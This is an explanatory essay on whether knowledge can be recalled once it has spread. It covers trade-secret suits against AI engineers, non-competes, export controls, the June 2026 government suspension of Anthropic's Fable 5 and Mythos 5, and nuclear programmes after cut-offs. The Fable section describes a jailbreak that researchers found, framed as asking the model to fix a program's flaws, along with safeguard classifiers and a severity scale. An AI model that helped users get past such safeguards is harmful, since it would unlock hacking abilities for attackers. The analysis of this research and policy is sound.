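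Suppose an engineer leaves an AI laboratory with its training code on a personal drive. The laboratory can ask a court to order her to hand over the drive, and an examiner can look for other copies. Now suppose she took no files but remembers the exact mix of books, code and web pages in the training data. If the laboratory kept that mix secret, she generally may not use or reveal it. A court can order her not to reveal it, but an examiner would have no files to search.

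Over four years she has also learned to notice early when a training run is going wrong. This is a general skill that she can use in any job. The law review note *Locating Inevitable Disclosure's Place in Trade Secret Analysis* explains that an employee's general knowledge is not a trade secret. If it were, experienced people could hardly change jobs within their field, and their employers would face less competition.

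The line between skill and secrets isn't always clear. The engineer's sense of when a run is failing may come partly from a dozen failed experiments that her old employer paid for and never published. She could avoid writing down the results for her new colleagues, but she would still know not to repeat the experiments.

### PepsiCo v. Redmond

Some employers have argued that a former employee in a similar job can't help using the old company's secrets, so a court should temporarily bar the person from that job. Lawyers call this theory *inevitable disclosure*. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the court's opinion.

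William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business, which had annual revenues of more than $500 million. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, whose sports drink Gatorade dominated a market that PepsiCo was trying to enter. He had signed a confidentiality agreement with PepsiCo. Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) notes that he had not signed a non-compete agreement.

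PepsiCo said Redmond knew its prices and its plans for 1995, including which local markets it would spend extra money to attack. It did not accuse him of taking documents. It argued that he would influence how Quaker priced and distributed its drinks, and would make those decisions with PepsiCo's plans in mind. Redmond and Quaker replied that he would be carrying out an existing plan to combine two distribution systems, and that PepsiCo's drinks reached shops in an entirely different way. The appeals court thought this missed the point, because Quaker could benefit from knowing PepsiCo's next moves without copying its methods. It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had left, "playbook in hand", to join the opposing team before a big game.

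The trial judge had barred Redmond from starting the job until the end of May 1995 and from ever disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The appeals court upheld both orders. It stressed that PepsiCo was trying to protect particular plans, not Redmond's general skills, and that he would have needed an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to ignore what he knew.

Redmond's honesty also mattered, because he had told his bosses he was still considering Quaker's offer when he had already accepted it. The trial judge concluded that he could not trust Redmond, whose own word would be the only practical check on whether he was using the secrets. The appeals court admitted that Redmond might only have been bargaining for better terms, but it let the finding stand.

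Courts had also intervened before a leak in earlier cases. FisherBroyles (2026) describes *Goodrich v. Wohlgemuth*, in which an engineer left the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich for a direct competitor. There was no evidence that he had disclosed anything, but an appeals court ordered an injunction against the threatened disclosure.

But knowing secrets and joining a rival was not enough by itself, even under the approach in *PepsiCo*. The opinion discusses an earlier case in which Teradyne complained that a competitor had hired several of its employees. The judge dismissed the complaint because Teradyne alleged only that the employees *could* misuse secrets and that it feared they would.

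### Limits on blocking a new job

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over trade secrets in federal court, but it limits what a judge can order. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge may forbid "actual or threatened misappropriation" but may not prevent a person from taking a job. Any conditions the judge places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not "merely on the information the person knows". The order also can't conflict with state laws against restraining people's work.

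This makes a claim based only on inevitable disclosure hard to win under the federal statute. An employer can still sue under state law, but states differ. California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, rejects inevitable disclosure entirely. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* cites *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, a 2002 decision in which a California court reasoned that the theory would turn ordinary employment contracts into agreements not to compete. California also doesn't treat mere possession of a secret as misappropriation.

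### xAI and its former engineers

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged in its complaint that Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares three days before quitting, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI said he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he took secrets and tried to hide it. Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

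On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily restricted Li in her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025). Li had three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to return any paper notes and list everywhere he had stored confidential information. Until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of it, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff.

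The order shows how much a court can do about files, even in California. Lin could restrict Li's work because there was evidence that he had taken something. The order also forbade Li to use or disclose xAI's confidential information, but the restriction on his work depended on deleting that information from places examiners could search. The restriction would have ended once they had finished, and Li could then have started a new job with his memory and skills intact.

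OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer. The withdrawal helped xAI keep its information from a rival, but it weakened the separate suit xAI filed against OpenAI that September, because Li never worked at OpenAI. xAI alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession and that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

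xAI tried again, pointing to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good, finding that xAI had not shown that he disclosed its secrets in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. That leaves a good deal of room for skills, and perhaps for secrets, to reach a competitor through ordinary job interviews.

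Even with evidence of theft, xAI might have struggled to prove that OpenAI used what was taken. Beck Reed Riden contrasts this with a stolen customer list, where the victim can see the competitor calling its customers. A training method may leave no recognisable trace in the finished model, and rival laboratories improve their models so often that one more improvement is weak evidence of a stolen method.

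The speed of a new company's progress can sometimes be evidence of copying. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and a former hardware manager of copying its code for a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position on the roof as WeRide. The judge granted an injunction before trial.

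### Apple and OpenAI

A larger dispute was still running in late 2026. In July, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, alleging that they had misused its secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices. The next month, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI and the two employees deny the allegations.

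The judge in Apple's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*, 2026). In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026).

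OpenAI countersued on 27 November. It claimed that an employee had worked there for six months, learned about an unreleased device and its future hardware plans, and taken documents back to Apple. Apple denied using him to get OpenAI's information. OpenAI also said that 400 people had left Apple to join it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Examiners can search 14 people's devices for Apple's files, but that search can't cover what the 400 remember about designing a phone.

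### Non-competes and paid leave

A non-compete agreement avoids some of these problems of proof. The employee promises not to work for a competitor for a set period after leaving, often six months or a year, so the old employer only has to show where she now works. Some employers pay her during that time. In Britain, where this is common in finance, people call it "garden leave", because she can garden but can't start her new job.

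In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule banning most non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore decides most cases. California refuses to enforce almost all non-competes, but a 2025 Florida law allows them to last up to four years for some highly paid employees.

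An AI laboratory in California can offer an engineer more money to stay, but it generally can't stop her from joining a rival as soon as she leaves. Laboratories elsewhere have more power to do so. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain and paying them during that period. Some of those affected worried that a year away from a fast-moving field would make them less attractive to employers.

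Both arrangements delay the use of what someone knows without removing any of it. The engineer on leave can't see her old employer's new experiments, and her knowledge of its plans gradually goes out of date. She can still read published papers and practise on her own computer, and once her leave ends she may lawfully use all of her general skill.

### How much knowledge moves with people

Economists have measured some of this movement with patents, which list their inventors and cite earlier inventions. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Singh and Agrawal compared patents inventors obtained before changing jobs with similar patents by other people. After a company hired an inventor, it cited that person's earlier patents about 219% more than it otherwise would have. Almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own ideas, and they remained surprisingly important to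 their new companies' use of those ideas over time. Because patents are public, the study can't show how many secrets also moved with the inventors.

Non-competes seem to discourage employees from changing jobs. Michigan had long banned their enforcement, but its legislature repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, while reforming the state's competition rules. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), used patents to track inventors in Michigan and in states that still refused enforcement. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to those in the other states. The effect was stronger for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, whose knowledge is presumably the most useful to a direct competitor.

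This can greatly reduce innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. They found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16–19% over the next ten years. Companies invested more when their staff found it harder to leave, but the slower spread of knowledge outweighed the benefit. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) found that inventors also became less innovative in states whose courts adopted inevitable disclosure.

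These studies measure the effect on all innovation, most of which is desirable. Someone who wants to slow the spread of a dangerous capability might accept less innovation, or even welcome it in that area. But a non-compete applies to a person's whole field of work, so it would also hold back harmless research.

### Memory chips and lithography machines

Two cases from the chip industry show what a company can gain from other companies' former employees. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung executives and researchers, over the leak of Samsung's process for making an advanced type of memory chip. The recipient was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese chipmaker. According to the prosecutors, one researcher copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand before leaving Samsung, avoiding the electronic trail that a download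 would have left.

The prosecutors said CXMT checked the stolen process and adapted it to its own equipment. In 2023, CXMT became the first Chinese company to mass-produce this class of memory chip. It still trailed the South Korean makers in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that AI processors need. If the allegations are true, the notes saved CXMT years of trial and error, but it also had the factories and engineers to use them.

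The machines that print the finest patterns on chips are much harder to reproduce. They use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Export controls have kept ASML from selling them to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype. Recruiters had looked for recently retired engineers of Chinese origin, who knew a lot and no longer had careers at ASML to protect.

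The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The team was using parts from older ASML machines and struggling to match the precision mirrors and lenses that ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The engineers had brought some of the know-how with them, but it didn't include everything that ASML's suppliers know. States building weapons have had similar trouble with tacit knowledge.

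An AI engineer who changes laboratories faces fewer such obstacles. Her new employer probably already has the processors, the data and a team that trains similar models, so what she remembers may be useful in her first week.

### How long a delay is worth having

Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law that nearly every US state has adopted, a court should end a trade-secret injunction on request once the information is no longer secret. *Getting the Remedy Just Right* (Cundiff, 2017) explains that the court can keep the injunction in place for a reasonable extra period. The extra time is meant to cancel the head start that the wrongdoer would otherwise have.

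The same reasoning applies to paid leave. Suppose a laboratory finds a better training method in January, and its rivals would discover it for themselves in September. If an engineer who knows the method leaves for a rival in March without any restriction, the rival gets it six months early. Three months of leave would reduce the rival's gain to three months, and six months would remove it. A full year would protect the method no better than six months, because the rival would have found it in September anyway.

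General skill can stay useful long after a period of leave ends. If the engineer's ability to rescue failing training runs stays useful for five years, a year of leave only delays the rival's benefit by a year. Delaying Redmond's job worked well partly because his most sensitive knowledge would go out of date. By June 1995, nearly half of the year covered by PepsiCo's annual plan had passed, though its strategic plan covered three years.

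For AI methods that go out of date within months, a delay of three to six months can be worth nearly as much as a permanent ban, if it starts before the engineer tells anyone. A delay is worth much less for lasting skills, or for a dangerous finding that never goes out of date, unless somebody uses the time to prepare for the finding's release. If the finding is a list of software flaws, for example, developers could use the delay to repair them.

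A developer has less power over a former customer than over a former employee. The customer hasn't promised to stay out of the field, and the developer can't keep her on salary until her knowledge is out of date. She can therefore use what she learned as soon as the developer closes her account.

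## Can export rules recall knowledge that has already been released?

The United States regulates some knowledge as if it were a shipment of goods. A company that explains a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign engineer in its California office may need the same licence it would need to send the blueprints to her home country. The regulations call such an explanation a *deemed export*. The government can refuse the licence, but nobody can take the explanation back once the engineer has heard it. In June 2026 the government used its export powers against hosted AI models, which fit these rules badly. Anthropic responded by shutting out all its customers.

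### When a conversation counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a deemed export as releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Technology means, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item. Source code is a program as programmers write it. The definition leaves out object code, the translated version that a computer runs, so letting a foreign colleague run a finished program isn't a deemed export.

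A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or when somebody explains it to her in speech or writing, even in a chat over lunch. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a national physics laboratory in California, also lists hands-on training. But the foreign person has to learn something for it to count as a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that someone who sees a machine briefly may not learn how to build it, and that being able to open a file is not a release.

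Naturalised citizens and permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also exempts people whom immigration law protects, such as refugees. For everyone else, the most recent citizenship or permanent residency usually decides which country's rules apply. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

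The regulations exempt published information, patents, ordinary university courses and most research meant for publication. For other technology, a company generally needs a licence to teach someone if it would need one to send the same information to her country, though the Bureau of Industry and Security has made exceptions. In September 2024, for example, the bureau's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on certain advanced metal 3D printers, a technology used to make parts for aircraft and missiles. A printer company needs a licence to teach a newly hired Chinese engineer how to design or build these machines, and officials refuse such licences by default. The company can teach a German engineer the same things without a licence. Because the control covers information for developing or producing the printers, it would not seem to stop the Chinese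 engineer from learning to run one.

### When a licence ends or a rule tightens

Officials treat a licence for the Chinese engineer as a decision about exporting to China, which makes sense because she may return there. Suppose the company gets a licence, and it expires after she has spent two years designing print heads. The company then has to stop showing her controlled designs she hasn't seen. It can't make her forget the ones she worked on, and the regulations don't require it to.

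She still has legal duties, because technology of American origin stays subject to the regulations wherever it goes. She may need a further licence to explain the designs to someone from a third country. Americans who work abroad have duties too. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security restated its long-standing view that these Americans release technology if they use know-how gained in the United States in a way that reveals it to foreigners. These duties resemble those of a former intelligence officer and are just as hard to enforce.

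Even this control ends if someone publishes the technology. During the 2016 revision, one commenter objected that a company could free controlled technology from the regulations by publishing it, and another called posting it on the internet a "loophole". The bureau confirmed that published technology is outside the regulations. It added that other laws deal with people who post information that isn't theirs.

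When the government tightens a rule, it often lets people who already have the knowledge keep their access. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this through "grandfathering clauses" in its 2024 rule. If the Chinese engineer already worked for the printer company and had access to the technology on 6 September 2024, she could keep that access and see future versions without a licence. A compatriot who joined a week later would need a licence, which officials would probably refuse. The government could have let the engineer keep access to the existing technology while restricting future versions, but it chose the broader exemption to avoid disrupting companies that depend on foreign experts.

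The bureau was even more lenient about quantum computing, where temporary residents earn more than half of the relevant American degrees. It gave a general licence for releases to people from China, Russia and other countries of concern, including new recruits. In return, their employers must report to the bureau every year and tell it within 30 days when such an employee leaves. If a report raises concerns, the bureau can require a licence for someone's continued access. Officials can therefore stop further releases to a particular person and learn when an expert leaves, but they can't recall the knowledge she already has.

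Export law works better against software that needs regular renewal. Since December 2024, the regulations have treated a licence key, the code that lets a customer run a program, like the program itself. Suppose a foreign factory has design software with a key that lasts until December, and in June the government starts to require an export licence for that software. The vendor then needs that licence to send a new key. Without a new key, the software stops working in December, even though the factory still has every file. This is expiring access, as with a six-day web certificate. The factory's engineers keep the designs they finished before December.

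### How well the government enforces the rule

For years the government knew little about how many releases happened without a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), an audit by Congress's watchdog, compared licences with work visas. From 2004 to 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. The Commerce Department licensed releases to 3,178 people from the same countries, about 0.3% as many. Most of the others may not have needed a licence, because not every engineer works with controlled technology, but the department had not checked how many needed one. It had also cut the number of visa applications it screened from 54,000 in 2001 to 150 in 2009.

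Enforcement was light in other ways. Over the same six years the department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unlicensed releases. Almost every licence came with security conditions, such as limits on which technology the person could see, but the department had no programme to check that employers followed them. It had started one in 2006 and dropped it after 2007. The department was also unsure how to apply one of the rule's definitions. The National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences on the department's advice, and 17 months later the department told the institutes they didn't need to apply.

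GAO later closed both recommendations as "not implemented". By then the department had improved its outreach and begun to monitor licence conditions, but it had never estimated how many foreign workers should have had licences.

A more recent audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), checked 76 of the 17,801 licences approved for exports to China over five years and found that officials had followed the rules every time. But since October 2022 companies had not needed a licence to share technology for advanced computing chips and chipmaking machines with Chinese nationals in the United States, because the government had decided that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk.

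Those companies still may not send the technology to China without permission. The government relies partly on the companies' own controls to prevent this, and the inspectors found that it had no programme to test whether those controls worked. Officials replied that companies have strong reason to be careful because a leak could ruin them. That is true of their most valuable secrets, but a company might care less about information that matters to an army and not to the company's competitors. The bureau eventually agreed to do more.

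Penalties have since risen sharply, from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The landmark cases in the report concern chipmaking equipment, design software and servers, which leave shipping records and invoices, unlike most conversations between engineers.

### Whether a model's answers are controlled technology

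A customer of a hosted AI model never receives the weights or the source code. By the bureau's 2016 reasoning, answering her questions would not release the model's design, because using the model doesn't ordinarily reveal how to build it, much as the Chinese engineer can run a 3D printer without learning how to make one.

It hasn't been clear that ordinary export rules cover the use of a hosted model, because a developer could treat hosted access as a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that its regulations "do not control services as such", with a few exceptions, such as help from Americans with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons.

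Export rules may apply separately to a model's answers. Suppose a Chinese citizen in Ohio asks a model how to build one of the controlled printers. If the answer includes an unpublished design that would let him do it, the answer looks like controlled technology, and giving it to him looks like a release. If the model only repeats a published textbook, the answer is exempt. An employer can review a blueprint once before showing it to a colleague, but a developer would have to make this judgement about millions of new answers a day, often without knowing who was asking or whether the information had been published.

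Responsibility is also hard to assign. Under the regulations, if a hacker breaks into a company's database and takes technology stored there, the hacker causes the release, not the company. A user who tricks a model past its safeguards (*jailbreaking*) resembles the hacker in some ways. But the model's developer built the system that composed the answer, while the hacked company only stored a file. A company can also be liable if it knew that someone would use the database to break the rules, and AI developers know that some users will try to jailbreak their models.

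The rules fit the developer's own staff better. An employee who uses a password to copy controlled technology causes a release, and anyone who gives her the password knowing this will happen needs the same permission as they would to share the technology itself. If the law treats weights as technology, it can cover staff who are able to copy them.

The government briefly treated weights that way. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule added entry 4E091 to the technology controls on the control list. The entry covered the weights of advanced models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, unless the developer had published them. It also covered the weights of some foreign-made models, including versions that someone had trained further or compressed. It did not cover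 access by foreign customers who only sent questions to a hosted model, because they did not receive the weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which calls the rule a "regulatory disaster", says it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it. The Bureau still had the entry for weights in its regulations on 7 April 2026, nearly a year later. When Anthropic released its new models that June, the only export control specific to AI models was one the government had said it would not enforce.

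### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to defend software against attack. Anthropic said that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

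Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models because it would not let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in court.

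The order to cut off foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models on. Kahn had reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m. the next day, so Anthropic took about seven hours at most to withdraw a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received evidence only verbally. Officials were worried about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix any flaws. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the administration feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the model. Bove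 also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

Neither of Anthropic's posts about the order identifies the regulation behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export powers against a particular frontier model. The government may have relied on a broad national security power or read the regulations differently from how the bureau explained them in 2016. Anthropic objected but complied, which left the legal question open.

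The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

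The classifier was a much narrower remedy than the order. A developer's server receives every request, so the developer can filter requests by content, but it can't automatically identify the person sending them. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 selectively because the government had approved a short list of organisations, but it had no equivalent list for the general public. To exclude foreigners from Fable 5, it would have had to check its customers' identity documents before the emergency. Even then, Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies suggests that it would have missed some people. A company in Texas might have built the model into a sales tool used by its staff in Madrid, and all their requests could reach Anthropic through a single American account.

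### The arguments over the order

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave users hardly anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Kimi result is stronger evidence than Anthropic's results with its own older models or OpenAI's, because the US government could in principle have ordered American developers to withdraw those models too, but it has no such power over a Chinese developer. A hostile user who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have used Kimi K2.7 for this task the same evening.

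The company also warned that if governments withdrew a model over every narrow jailbreak, developers would hardly be able to release new models, since no developer can yet prevent jailbreaks entirely. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools (including weaker models), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily other people could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion. The scale would make decisions more consistent, though a developer with a product to sell has an interest in low scores.

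Critics outside the company thought the order contradicted the government's other policies. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish", pointing out that the same government wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping its best models from the British. The order also looked odd beside existing export rules, which as of 2024 let a Chinese engineer in California learn about controlled chip technology without a licence. Under the order, a British accountant could not use Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet for part of June 2026.

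Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, worried that the order would lead Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. If he was right, the order could have spread more capability than it contained. An engineer who helped to train Fable 5 knows far more about building such a model than a customer could learn by using it. Denying her access to the finished model gives her a reason to take that knowledge to a competitor abroad.

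Others blamed Anthropic, which had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for broad release and then sold the public a version of the same technology with safeguards. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote, in a post that Kahn quotes, that a company which describes its product "as a munition in every press release" will eventually find a government that believes it. This criticism has some merit, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's hacking skills make it attractive to attackers. Officials who took that seriously had reason to act quickly on news of a jailbreak, but less reason to keep the models off for two weeks after this one turned out to be minor.

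### What users kept

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models but didn't publish an estimate of what people had gained from using it before the shutdown. The model had been available for a little over three days, which is too short to learn a trade but long enough for a programmer to scan several large programs for flaws and save the results. The order didn't require users to delete anything, and Anthropic would have had no practical way to make them.

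The company was unusually well placed to study what users could still do without Fable 5, because it keeps customers' data from the model for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. In principle, it still had a record of nearly all of the model's output. Investigators could have searched those records for serious flaws, or asked a sample of users to repeat a task without the model. Nobody appears to have published either kind of study, so the June case provides good evidence of how fast a developer can shut off a hosted model, but almost no evidence of what users can still do afterward.

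### Cutting off chips that a laboratory still needs

Export controls do more when the recipient needs a continuing supply. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew authorisations that had let South Korean and Taiwanese companies bring American chipmaking equipment and supplies into their factories in China without individual licences. The companies kept their machines and the knowledge to run them. But a chip factory uses up materials every day, so the bureau can now use licences to control how much the factories produce and how advanced their chips are.

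A newer rule puts the same pressure on AI laboratories. In November 2026 the United States restricted remote use of advanced chips, where a laboratory rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips.

A laboratory that rents chips needs continued access to them, just as the fraudster needs continued access to a model to hold thousands of conversations. Training each new model takes an enormous amount of computing, as do the experiments beforehand. Suppose a laboratory releases a major model every six months, and losing its rented chips doubles the gap to a year. Over the next three years it would release three models instead of six.

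Losing chips can slow down the laboratory's next model because that model doesn't exist yet, though the delay would be shorter if the laboratory found other chips or learned to train models with less computing. The June order hardly delayed anyone who wanted to find the flaws in Amazon's report, since Kimi K2.7 already existed. A chip rule would not remove that model either, because Moonshot can keep running it on any suitable chips it has.

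## What happened when states were cut off after they had learned?

Britain and China each lost a partner's help with nuclear weapons after their scientists had begun to learn from it. Both still built a bomb, but they needed years to fill the gaps the cut-offs left. The United States ended its cooperation with Britain at the start of 1947, and Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. The Soviet Union withdrew the last of its nuclear specialists from China in August 1960, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

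### Britain after 1946

Scientists in Britain, some of them refugees from fascism, led the way in arguing that an atomic bomb was feasible. From 1943 Britain was the junior partner in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build one. More than twenty members of a British mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, but the Americans kept British scientists out of the factories that made plutonium.

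In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information. The restrictions covered civilian as well as military data, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The act took effect on 1 January 1947 and cut off Britain and Canada despite a wartime agreement to cooperate, according to the UK Defence Journal.

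The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe what Britain did next in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The British had left their written records at Los Alamos, as agreed. Back home, they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the American bomb without repeating all the work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had been spying for the Soviet Union, remembered the most because he had been collecting information to pass on. He had also taken papers with him.

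The team could list the bomb's components and explain the principle behind it. But nobody had worked on every part of the project, and its members often knew what a finished component should be like but not how to make it. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still in New Mexico. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

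Britain took five years to make its bomb, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project, and ended up with a different design from the one it had set out to copy. The 1946 act was only partly to blame. Britain also had fewer resources for producing nuclear material, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

In 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Fuchs, but nobody on its team had worked at Los Alamos. It took four years to build a copy, even though Stalin gave the work enormous priority. The Soviets had to redo much of the original work, as did the British, who had some Los Alamos veterans but few of the documents.

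### China after 1960

The Soviet Union deliberately taught China nuclear technology for a few years. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, Shen and Xia (2012) use Chinese and Russian archives to argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered nuclear aid mainly because he needed Mao Zedong's support against rivals at home. From 1954 the aid was for peaceful research, and an agreement in October 1957 extended it to weapons. By the end of 1959, the Soviets had sent 233 experts to help design and build China's nuclear industry, and about 260 Chinese had received training in nuclear engineering and design.

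The Soviet government limited what its specialists could teach the Chinese. Each weapons expert could lecture only on the part of a 1951 bomb that he had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders refused to share a newer bomb. Some advisers had no instructions about what was secret and feared punishment, so they kept quiet or repeated things that had already appeared in newspapers. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks".

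In 1958 China shelled an island off Taiwan without consulting the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev began to regret his promises to China, which included a teaching model of a nuclear bomb and its blueprints. According to one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. In June 1959 the Soviets told China that they would not send the model for the time being. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

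The Soviets had promised to help with 30 industrial projects, but only nine were complete that September. Nine had to shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they hadn't yet mastered the key technology.

But China's weapons institute had already begun its own research on a bomb in early 1960, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The government named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. The ministry in charge planned to master the technology in five years and have bombs in stock in eight. China first tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the refusal.

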